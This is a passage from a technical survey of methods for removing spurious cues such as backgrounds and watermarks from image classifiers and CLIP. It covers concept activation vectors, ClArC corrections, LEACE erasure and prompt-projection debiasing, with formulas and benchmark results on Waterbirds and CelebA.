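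The most common hidden requirement is attribute labels for tuning. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their comparison but chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no such labels. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over their four datasets, fell by 10.4 points for subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO and 19.7 for JTT. They conclude that attribute labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Liu and colleagues saw a similar drop with JTT, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both lower scores are below those of their ERM baseline, which was tuned with the labels. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using labelled validation images to fit the model, as DFR does, and not only to tune it.

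The labelled set can be fairly small. JTT scored 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% when they used a twentieth. A twentieth contains about seven waterbirds on land, so a single photograph changes the measured accuracy of that group by around 15 points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, also found tuning unreliable with very few minority images. The benchmark's balanced backgrounds understate this problem. With the training set's proportions, the full Waterbirds validation set would include only about 14 waterbirds on land.

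## Concept activation vectors and the ClArC corrections

A shortage of labelled minority images also limits repairs that work inside the network, although these use the labels differently. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which Anders, Weber and colleagues introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), uses them to estimate a direction for the cue and then makes the network ignore that direction. The procedure has four steps:

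1. Choose a layer and split the network there. Let a be an image's activation vector at that layer and f̃ the later layers, so that f̃(a) gives the class scores.
2. Collect activations from images of one class, some with the cue and some without it.
3. Estimate a concept activation vector (CAV) v, of length 1, that points from the images without the cue to those with it.
4. Correct the activations, or retrain the later layers, so that the output depends less on v.

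Using only one class in step 2 keeps class information out of v, but on Waterbirds it means comparing 1,057 waterbirds on water with only 56 on land. If the layer has 2,048 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group, sampling noise adds an error of typical length 6.2 to the difference between the two average activations. A cue that shifts every feature by 0.14 standard deviations produces a true difference of about the same length, so the estimated direction would be about 45° from the true one.

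Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, also found that CAVs get worse with few example images. They make up for the shortage by training the CAV to respond to a shared pool of images as strongly as CLIP's embedding of the concept's description does. In a ResNet-18, this raised the average accuracy of CAVs at detecting their concepts from 68.9% to 77.5%. However, the corrections need the concept's direction, and accurate detection doesn't guarantee that the CAV has found it.

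The best layer depends on the cue. Networks usually represent colours and edges in early layers and objects in later ones. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) used the last convolutional layer throughout but described the choice of layer as an open question.

### Finding the cue with Spectral Relevance Analysis

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) helps people find cues they have not thought of. It uses attribution maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to the network's decision. Anders and colleagues compute these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network to the pixels, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. If a network recognizes some images by a watermark, the maps for those images should look alike even when the photographs do not.

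For each class, the analysis runs as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, which gives a graph.
3. Compute a few eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. These give every image a short list of coordinates, and images in the same tightly linked part of the graph get similar coordinates.
4. Cluster the images by these coordinates.
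5. Score how far apart the clusters are relative to their spread, and rank the classes by this score.
6. Look at the clusters in the highest-ranked classes and decide which of them reflect a spurious cue.

Membership in a suspicious cluster then serves as the cue label for estimating a CAV. A person still judges which clusters are suspicious, but reviews a few clusters instead of thousands of images. The controlled comparison below measures how accurate these labels are.

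On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues found a cluster of garbage trucks with the same watermark, cartons with a watermark in Chinese characters, and stoles on mannequins whose heads had high relevance. Simpler outlier detection can miss such cues. When they put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplanes in another dataset, a search for unusual activations did no better than chance at finding the altered images, because a patched aeroplane still produces activations typical of aeroplanes. The search worked perfectly when the patch was on images of other classes relabelled as aeroplanes.

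SpRAy misses some cues too. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each with a colour added to 20% of the images of one digit. The network trained with coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for eights, but its attribution maps did not form separate clusters. In the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters were harmless, and only the third showed a cue, men's bare upper bodies. So neither a low nor a high score establishes whether a class has a problem.

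### Classifier weights and pattern CAVs

The traditional way to estimate a CAV is to train a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine, to distinguish images with the cue from images without it, and use the classifier's weight vector as the CAV. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that this vector can point well away from the concept, because the weights that best separate the two sets of images also compensate for unrelated variation.

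Suppose a timestamp raises unit 1 by 1 and leaves unit 2 unchanged, so its direction is (1, 0). Other image features make both units vary with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If this variation is normally distributed, the best linear classifier for detecting the timestamp has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting 0.8 times unit 2 cancels much of the noise in unit 1. This weight vector is 39° from the timestamp's direction, so projecting it out leaves 62% of the length of the timestamp's effect.

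Pahde and colleagues instead estimate what the cue does to each unit. With t as the cue label, their pattern CAV is

v ∝ cov(a, t) / var(t)

When t is 0 or 1, the right-hand side equals the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. In the example it gives (1, 0), because variation unrelated to the cue cancels out in the averages. Scale also matters, because multiplying the unit that carries the cue by 1,000 shrinks a classifier's weight on it in proportion, while the pattern CAV grows with the unit.

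Researchers can measure the error by adding a cue to an image and recording how the activations change. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, did this with a green box in FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. When they computed CAVs in a ResNet-18 from pairs of images that differed only in the box, the pattern CAV had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the change in activations, compared with 0.10 for the CAV from classifier weights. With ordinary images from the dataset, the figures fell to 0.56 and 0.04.

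Pahde and colleagues point out that classifier weights are still better for detecting whether a cue is present. Because a pattern CAV is a difference of averages, it also includes any feature that correlates with the cue, such as darkness if the timestamped photographs are darker than the rest.

### Projective, augmentative and RR-ClArC

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) changes the activations when the network is in use and needs no retraining:

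a′ = a − v (v·(a − z⁻))

Here z⁻ is the average activation of images without the cue. The formula is ordinary projection plus a shift, which sets every activation's component along v to the average for clean images instead of to zero. If the next step is a linear score w·a + b, one can instead project w, as before, and add (v·w)(v·z⁻) to b.

The method assumes that all other concepts are perpendicular to v. Clean images would then have nearly the same position along v, and the correction would hardly move them. The method also suits timestamps, which an image may lack, better than the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Every bird there has land or water behind it, so someone has to choose land, water, or a point in between as the clean reference.

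Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) does the reverse during a further round of training. It moves activations to z⁺, the average position of images that have the cue:

a′ = a − v (v·(a − z⁺))

Anders and colleagues apply this to a random share of activations from every class and retrain the layers after the chosen one. The cue then appears in all classes and no longer helps tell them apart, so training should reduce the network's reliance on it.

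Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), from Dreyer and colleagues, penalizes that reliance directly. It adds this term, multiplied by a strength λ, to the training loss:

L_RR = (∇ₐf̃(a)·v)²

For a single class score, the dot product is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along v. The penalty is zero when a small step along v does not change the score. All layers up to the chosen one stay frozen, because training them could move the cue to a different direction.

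With several classes, the method replaces f̃ with m·f̃, where m contains one weight per class. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 corrects only that class. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues randomly set each weight to −1 or 1 for every image. If all the weights were 1, sensitivities of +2 and −2 in two classes would cancel and add nothing to the penalty. With random signs, the expected penalty is the sum of the squared sensitivities, so both classes' sensitivities are penalized.

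For a linear classifier, the penalty is (w·v)². A large λ therefore makes w perpendicular to v, as projection does, but lets the other weights adapt. For a network with several remaining layers, the penalty limits only the effect of small changes to the training activations. Adding a whole timestamp is a large change, so it may still alter the prediction.

### The RR-ClArC experiments

Dreyer and colleagues tested the three corrections on four cues. They hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixel values in ISIC 2019 skin-lesion photographs, brightened some hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, and added timestamps to ImageNet photographs. Each of these artificial cues appeared in only one class during training. The fourth cue occurs naturally in CelebA, where collars correlate with non-blond hair because many of the dark-haired men wear suits.

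They fine-tuned all the networks for ten epochs, used pattern CAVs, and chose λ on validation images. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images, then on test images with the cue.

| Network | Data | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Bone age | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| VGG-16 | ISIC | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
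| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| VGG-16 | CelebA | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| ResNet-18 | Bone age | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| ResNet-18 | ISIC | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ResNet-18 | CelebA | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
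| EfficientNet-B0 | Bone age | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ISIC | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CelebA | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the cue in eleven of the twelve cases and tied for the highest in the other. It gained 10 to 28 points over the uncorrected network on these images and lost at most 5.5 points on clean images. P-ClArC was much less reliable. It nearly matched RR-ClArC on some tasks, but in four cases it lost more than 10 points on clean images. These figures are not worst-group accuracies.

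An older method, which penalizes sensitivity to pixels inside a marked region, did almost as well on collars. It hardly helped with brightness, which affects the whole image, so there is no region to mark.

RR-ClArC can also avoid harming classes that legitimately use a similar feature. The ImageNet timestamps appeared on pictures of the tench, a fish, but digits matter for recognizing a digital clock. P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on clocks and similar classes, while RR-ClArC, applied only to the tench class, did not.

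The type of CAV affects these results. Pahde and colleagues used RR-ClArC on a ResNet-18 that had learned to rely on timestamps in skin-lesion photographs. A pattern CAV raised accuracy on timestamped images from 54% to 73% but lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 76%. Four kinds of classifier weights reached only 54% to 60% on the timestamped images. On the brightened X-rays, with the same architecture, logistic regression weights reached 74%, compared with 67% for the pattern CAV. A better-aligned direction usually helps, but it can also remove more of any useful information along it.

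### Correcting only some images

P-ClArC reduces accuracy mostly on images without the cue. Bareeva and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of FunnyBirds, adding a green box to 33% of the class 0 training images and relabelling those images as class 1. An uncorrected ResNet-18 classified 98.8% of clean birds correctly, but 12.1% of birds with the box. After P-ClArC, accuracy on clean birds fell to 40.1%. The network had learned similar directions for the box and for class 1, so removing the box's direction made it classify ordinary class 1 birds as class 0.

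Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC) applies P-ClArC only when an image meets a condition. A function r(x) returns the set of cues to remove from image x, and if the set is empty, the activations stay as they are. The condition can be that the network predicts a certain class, that a detector finds the cue, or both. A stricter version might require that the cue affects the prediction, or that an expert asks for the correction.

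Applying the projection only when the box detector found a box gave 97.6% accuracy on clean birds. Applying it whenever the model predicted class 1 left accuracy at 40.1%, because that condition selects exactly the clean birds whose classification the projection harms.

Accuracy on birds with the box rose to 97.0%, but this is weak evidence that the network had begun to classify by the bird itself. The published F1 scores match those expected if the network corrected with P-ClArC assigned every clean bird to class 0 and every test bird with the box belonged to class 0. In that case, a network that assigned every corrected image to class 0 would score at least as well on the birds with the box.

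The results on real skin-lesion photographs are more informative. The cues there were plasters, skin markings and reflections.

| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |

These accuracies are for clean images, where a correction can usually do no better than leave accuracy unchanged. When Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every test image, VGG-16 scored 20.1% uncorrected, 56.8% with P-ClArC and 27.4% with R-ClArC under both conditions. The conditions failed to trigger on many images that needed correcting. Even when they trigger correctly, the projection can remove useful information from the images it changes. A detector also offers little protection on Waterbirds, because every image has a background to detect.

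### What linear erasure guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a linear correction hides a concept from every linear classifier. They prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier predicts the concept with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The average activation is the same for every value of the concept.
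- Every activation feature has zero covariance with the concept label.

The proof's main idea is that, with a convex loss, a linear classifier can do no better on a set of points than it would if each point were replaced by the average of its concept group. If all the averages are equal, the classifier can do no better than making the same prediction for every point.

A linear correction therefore hides the concept exactly when it makes the covariance between activations and concept label zero. For a binary concept, this covariance is parallel to the pattern CAV, so projecting out the pattern CAV removes it on the images used to estimate the CAV, while projecting out a classifier's weights generally does not.

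LEACE is the correction that meets the condition while changing the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the direction that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The resulting projection is usually oblique, because features correlated with the concept can help reconstruct the rest of the activation.

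The guarantee concerns averages over all images, which is a problem when the class and the cue are correlated. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that erasure over the whole dataset must then either destroy the linear class signal or leave the cue linearly readable within at least one class. In the Waterbirds training set, the share of waterbirds is 84 percentage points higher among images with water than among those with land. Suppose a linear score separates the two kinds of bird by a distance d on either background. For water and land images to have the same average score, water images must score 0.84d lower than land images of the same class. This reverses the bias and makes the two common groups hard to tell apart, since a typical waterbird on water scores only 0.16d above a landbird on land, while a waterbird on land scores 1.84d above a landbird on water.

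He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four image encoders, including CLIP. In all four, the erased attribute remained detectable among images of the same class. Their version removes the average difference within each class. On chest X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE, but it needs a group label for every image used to fit it.

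### Traces that survive and information that is lost

Later nonlinear layers in a network can still recover a concept that has been hidden from linear classifiers, for example when two groups have the same average activation but different spreads. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent all nonlinear recovery without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They extend LEACE to every layer of a language model in turn, but the guarantee at each layer still covers only linear classifiers. It also holds only for the data used to fit the correction, so a linear classifier may still detect traces of the concept in new images.

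Retraining can also bring a bias back. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's embeddings of short biographies, then used the embeddings to predict each person's profession. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the difference to 0.158. After erasure, the average embeddings of men and women are equal over all professions but can still differ within a profession, and the refitted classifier could use those differences.

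The opposite problem, losing information about the class, is serious on Waterbirds even when the exact location of the background is known. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) outlined the bird in every training image and measured whether each of the 2,048 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet responded more to the bird or to the background. A linear classifier on all the neurons scored 60.2% on the worst group, and keeping only the 100 neurons most focused on the bird raised this to 67.7%. With DINOv2, a newer vision model, dropping background neurons made the results worse, probably because most of its neurons respond to both.

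A linear transformation separated the bird from the background better. Darbinyan and colleagues trained an autoencoder to split the ResNet-50 features into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. A classifier trained on the 20 main components of the bird part reached 81.7%, close to the 82.9% reached by a classifier trained on the original features of images with balanced backgrounds. However, the autoencoder needed a group label for every training image, and anyone who has those labels can use group DRO or subsampling instead.

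## Projecting spurious text directions out of CLIP's class prompts

An easier way to get a cue's direction is to embed a written description of the cue with CLIP. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) uses these directions to repair a zero-shot classifier without images or training, changing only the embeddings of the class prompts.

### Cosines between class and attribute prompts

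Chuang and colleagues first measured the cosine similarity between each class prompt and prompts for the spurious attribute.

| Dataset | Class prompt | Attribute prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | Land 0.75, water 0.66 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird | Land 0.65, water 0.70 |
| CelebA | Dark hair | Male 0.83, female 0.78 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Male 0.77, female 0.85 |

Differences between cosines are better evidence of bias than high cosines alone, because CLIP gives most short picture descriptions similar embeddings. The land prompt is 0.10 closer to "landbird" than to "waterbird", and the water prompt is 0.04 closer to "waterbird". Going from the land prompt to the water prompt therefore moves the score 0.14 toward waterbird, although neither prompt mentions a bird. On CelebA, going from "male" to "female" moves the score 0.13 toward blond.

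The image embeddings have a similar bias. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) examined ViT-L/14, a large CLIP model with a transformer image encoder. The prompt "a photo of a waterbird" was closer to landbirds on water than to waterbirds on land, using a distance that accounts for the spread of each group.

### Plain projection

Let the columns of a matrix A be the embeddings of the attribute prompts. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues use eight, including "This is a land background" and "This is a picture of an ocean". To clean a class prompt z, subtract the combination Ac of these columns that leaves a remainder perpendicular to all of them:

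Aᵀ(z − Ac) = 0, so c = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz

The cleaned prompt is z − Ac = P₀z, where

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

The factor Aᵀ measures how much z overlaps with each attribute prompt. The inverse (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for overlap among the attribute prompts, so that "ocean" and "water background" do not count twice. Multiplying by A then gives the vector to subtract from z.

The projection P₀ removes at least 56% of the squared length of a landbird prompt that has a cosine of 0.75 to the land prompt. Much of what it removes is probably common to all prompts, so losing it matters little when comparing two classes. But an attribute prompt can also contain information about the class, and P₀ removes that too.

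### Calibration with pairs of prompts

The calibrated version adds pairs of prompts that name the same class with different attributes, such as "a landbird in the forest" and "a landbird in the ocean". After a good projection, both should end up at nearly the same point, since only the landbird is left. With S as the set of pairs, the new matrix P minimizes

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

The first term keeps P close to the plain projection, and the second pulls the members of each pair together. Now write D for the average of (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ over the pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives P − P₀ + λPD = 0, and therefore

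P* = P₀(I + λD)⁻¹

The matrix D records the directions in which a prompt's embedding changes when the background changes but the bird does not. If s is the average squared change along one of D's eigenvectors, the factor (I + λD)⁻¹ multiplies the embedding's component along that eigenvector by 1/(1 + λs). Chuang and colleagues set λ to 1,000. The component then shrinks to 0.4% of its length if every pair differs by 0.5 along the eigenvector, shrinks to 9% if every pair differs by 0.1, and stays the same if the pairs do not differ. P₀ then removes any part of the embedding that still lies along the attribute prompts.

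At this value of λ, calibration is close to a second projection that differs mainly in what it removes. Subtracting "a landbird in the ocean" from "a landbird in the forest" cancels the bird and most of the shared wording, leaving the effect of the background words in a sentence about birds.

The factor (I + λD)⁻¹ maps a class prompt to the nearest vector that is about equally similar to both members of each pair. A larger λ enforces this more strictly. Applying P₀ afterwards can make the similarities unequal.

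### Results for ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14

The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| CLIP model | Data | Zero-shot | Plain projection | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 39.6% / 77.3% | 48.1% / 83.6% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 75.9% / 82.3% | 61.4% / 86.4% | 82.2% / 84.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 45.3% / 84.4% | Uncertain | 68.8% / 84.5% |
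| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 72.8% / 87.6% | 71.1% / 87.0% | 76.1% / 86.2% |

The uncertain Waterbirds entry is probably a copying error. Chuang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%, an average of 86.4% and a gap of 25.0 points for it, the same three numbers as for ResNet-50 on CelebA. Their ablation table repeats the CelebA result, so the Waterbirds one is more likely to be wrong. *PRISM* lists the Waterbirds score as 45.3%, but that is also the zero-shot score in the original table and may be another error.

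Plain projection is unreliable even without that entry. On CelebA with ResNet-50, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points while raising average accuracy by 4.1. A likely explanation is that it moved the boundary between the classes. All image embeddings share a large component, and its dot product with the class direction acts as a threshold. Projection changes this threshold as well as the classifier's sensitivity to gender. If the new threshold favours dark hair, the much larger class, average accuracy rises while accuracy falls for blond people of both genders.

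Calibration raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, it reached 81.6% without P₀, so it accounted for nearly all of the gain. On Waterbirds, calibration alone reached only 55.6%, compared with 74.0% for the two together. The pairs need to include the class name. When Chuang and colleagues used pairs that described only the attribute, worst-group accuracy fell to 57.5% on Waterbirds and to 52.8% on CelebA, far below the unrepaired classifier.

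They also tested image search on a set of faces, with queries such as "a photo of a smart person". For ViT-L/14, plain projection worsened the gender imbalance among the top 1,000 results, from roughly 61% of one gender to 71%. Calibration left the gender imbalance almost unchanged but reduced racial imbalance.

Chuang and colleagues emphasize that their method can have a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy than methods trained on labelled images. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the gap is 4.7 points, compared with 5.7 for a contrastive adapter, a small network trained on top of CLIP. But the adapter is more accurate both on the worst group (83.7%) and on average (89.4%). The DFR result in the same table uses group labels predicted by CLIP instead of real ones.

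The method runs without images, but Chuang and colleagues chose λ after seeing that worst-group accuracy rose with it, and measuring that accuracy requires group labels. The choice of λ hardly matters, since λ = 200 still gives 71.8% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50.

A nonlinear method can do better if it also has unlabelled images. *FairerCLIP* (2024) learns new image and text representations that depend as little as possible on CLIP's prediction of the attribute. Without training labels, its worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 was 78.1% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, though it used attribute labels on validation images for tuning. With ResNet-50, it did about as well as calibrated projection on Waterbirds and slightly worse on CelebA.

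### Background directions from text and from images

A written description may not match the way CLIP represents a background in images. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) compared background vectors derived from text with those derived from images. For each Waterbirds image, they removed one background vector from the image embedding and then classified the result with the usual prompts. Most versions chose the vector using the image's true background, so they show what removal could achieve when the background is known and are not practical repairs.

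| Source of the removed vector | Worst group, CLIP ViT | Worst group, CLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67% | 36.14% |
| Text: land or water body | 17.45% | 26.64% |
| Text: ocean, lake, forest or bamboo forest | 46.57% | 44.24% |
| Any scene photograph | 42.68% | 48.29% |
| Photograph of land or water, to match | 54.83% | 66.82% |
| Photograph of the same kind of scene | 57.94% | 71.34% |
| The exact background photograph | 55.45% | 75.23% |

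Removing the general text roughly halved the ViT's worst-group accuracy, and even removing an arbitrary scene photograph instead worked better. More specific words helped, but matching photographs helped more. The matching photographs also lowered the ViT's average accuracy from 90.4% to about 87%.

The algebra of projection suggests why photographs work better. Removing a unit vector v from an image x changes its score x·w by −(v·x)(v·w), where w is the class direction. If v is the embedding of the background photograph, v·w is the score the empty scene would get, which is the bias that needs removing. If v comes from text, v·w only measures how much closer a phrase is to one class prompt than to the other. For a waterbird on land, the projection moves the score in the right direction only if the word "land" is closer to the landbird prompt than to the waterbird prompt, which depends on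 the wording.

This explanation assumes that an image's embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested this by pasting objects onto backgrounds 300,000 times. In CLIP, the combined image's embedding had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the sum of the object's and background's separate embeddings, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for networks trained on ordinary class labels. Part of the 0.8 must come from what all image embeddings have in common, so the figure overstates how cleanly the two parts separate.

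Text embeddings also contain things that the text does not mention. Dai and Joshi found that "a photo of a camel" is more similar to desert pictures without camels than to pictures of pasture, while the reverse holds for "a photo of a cow". The prompt for a desert is closer to camels than to cows. Projecting out "desert" would therefore also remove some of the information about camels. Dai and Joshi found no such difference for dogs in forests and deserts, so the problem varies by concept.

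The errors in text and images also differ. When *PRISM* classified written descriptions of birds in various places as if they were images, worst-group accuracy was 33.1%, close to the 38.3% for real images. But the lowest-scoring group in text, one of the two with mismatched backgrounds, scored 87.6% in images, so a text-only repair could correct a bias that the images do not have.

Photographs also helped when Dai and Joshi replaced the prompts with a linear classifier trained by ERM. Removing the span of 20 random nature photographs, without using background labels, raised the ViT's worst-group accuracy from 72.27% to 82.40%, but the ResNet's by only 1.4 points.

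Their CelebA experiment used a meaningless string of letters and digits as a control. Projecting out its text embedding raised the ViT's worst-group accuracy from 47.22% to 61.67%, and projecting out text naming the person's gender raised it to 68.33%. The string therefore produced about two-thirds of the gender text's gain without containing any information about gender. The probable cause is again a shift in the threshold, this time in favour of blond hair. Using photographs of a bald man and a bald woman instead of text raised the accuracy to 79.37%, so the images had an effect beyond that of the meaningless string.

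Zaazou and Thomas use the additive structure to retrain the image encoder. They average the embeddings of one cut-out object on many random backgrounds, then train the encoder to output that average for the object on any background. A linear classifier on the retrained encoder's embeddings exceeded 90% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, even with no minority-group images in its training data. However, they retrained the encoder on birds and scenes from the same two photograph collections as the benchmark.

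### Averaging prompts over backgrounds

A simpler repair is to mention every background in the class prompts. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, embed each combination of class y and attribute a, then average over the attributes:

u_y = (1/|A|) Σ_a z(y, a)

Here |A| is the number of attribute values. Trager and colleagues call the resulting vectors ideal words. If z(y, a) is the sum of a constant, a class part and an attribute part, averaging gives both classes the same attribute part, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. They prove that the embeddings have this form exactly when the model treats class and attribute as independent given any image. The embeddings of real phrases only approximate this form. For example, "green house" can mean a glasshouse, so they average "green" over several objects to isolate the colour.

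Ideal words reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.6% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, using ViT-L/14 and the same prompts as Chuang and colleagues. Calibrated projection reached 68.8% and 76.1%. Averaging does surprisingly well, given that it does not make the class direction perpendicular to the background. If the word "waterbird" itself suggests water, that association can survive the averaging.

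*PRISM* learns a linear map from descriptions written by a language model. As in calibration, the training loss pulls together descriptions of the same class with different attributes. It also penalizes descriptions of different classes with the same attribute if their similarity exceeds a margin, which protects the class information. With ViT-L/14, this gave worst-group scores of 84.2% on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA, the highest among the text-only methods here.

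A smaller version, PRISM-mini, uses the formula for P₀ with attributes suggested by the language model, and scored 69.5% on Waterbirds. It projects both images and prompts, which gives the same dot products as projecting the prompts alone, so its advantage over the earlier plain projection must come from different prompts or from details such as rescaling. The full method also depends heavily on the choice of language model. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 58.9% with a Llama model to 84.0% with GPT-4o, compared with 72.8% for zero-shot CLIP.

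### Choosing the wording

Small changes in prompt wording can have large effects on accuracy. Liu and Lu (2024), in *DoubleCCA*, added random words or characters to the class prompts. This helped ViT-L/14 but reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds almost to zero for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a smaller transformer. Adding descriptions of possible backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy for all four models tested; for ViT-L/14, it rose from 44.64% to 59.98%.

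Their own method combines CLIP's prompt embeddings with those of a separate language model, using 500 random sentences per class to align the two. It raised the ViT-L/14 score from 44.64% to 51.78% without background descriptions. That improvement probably amounts to four photographs, because most of their Waterbirds scores correspond to whole numbers of images out of 56. This matches the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, not the 642 in the test set.

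*SAGE*, a 2026 paper unrelated to the image-generation method of the same name, chooses a prompt template for each image without requiring anyone to name the spurious attribute. It fills 80 general templates, such as "a photo of a …", with the class names. For each template, it subtracts the image's lowest class similarity from its highest. It then classifies the image with the template that gives the largest difference.

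| Worst-group accuracy | One random template | All 80 averaged | Template chosen by *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 45.8% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 39.6% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| Waterbirds, mean of five models | 40.1% | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| CelebA, mean of five models | 74.9% | 73.2% | 80.6% |

The gains are modest, and on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 a random template did better. The argument for the method is that a biased prompt brings the two class scores close together, so a wide separation indicates less bias. But with two classes, the separation is the size of the score difference, whichever class scores higher. A template that strongly associates landbirds with forests would give a waterbird in a forest a wide separation and the wrong label. *SAGE* finds that templates with larger separations tend to have higher worst-group accuracy, but it tests this only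 on CelebA, where the unrepaired classifiers already do fairly well on the worst group.

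## Shifting CLIP's image embeddings along text-derived directions

Several methods edit CLIP's image embeddings instead of the class prompts, though most still derive the edit directions from text. (DIAL, covered below, removes sparse concepts from the same embeddings.) A fixed projection gives the same predictions whether it is applied to the image embeddings or to the class prompts, so editing the images has an effect that editing the prompts can't only if the edit differs between images.

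### RoboShot

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, ask a language model which features matter, so nobody has to know in advance that the background is the trouble. Their method, RoboShot, works as follows:

1. Ask the language model for the spurious differences between the classes and, separately, for the true visual differences. For Waterbirds, it might answer "water background" and "land background" to one question, and "long beak" and "short beak" to the other.
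2. Embed both phrases of each pair, subtract one embedding from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives harmful directions and helpful directions.
3. Replace each of the two sets with perpendicular vectors that span the same space.
4. Project every harmful direction out of the image embedding x.
5. Amplify every helpful direction u: x ← x + (u·x)u, which doubles the component along u.
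6. Classify the result with the usual class prompts.

Adila and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions. The first coordinate runs from land to water and the second from waterbird to landbird. A landbird over water lies at (0.7, 0.3), the waterbird prompt at (0.4, −0.6) and the landbird prompt at (−0.4, 0.6). The image scores 0.1 for waterbird and −0.1 for landbird, so CLIP misclassifies it. If the language model's harmful direction is slightly off, at (0.9, 0.1), projecting it out moves the image to about (−0.02, 0.22), which scores 0.14 for landbird. Amplifying the helpful direction (0.1, 0.9) raises that score to 0.26.

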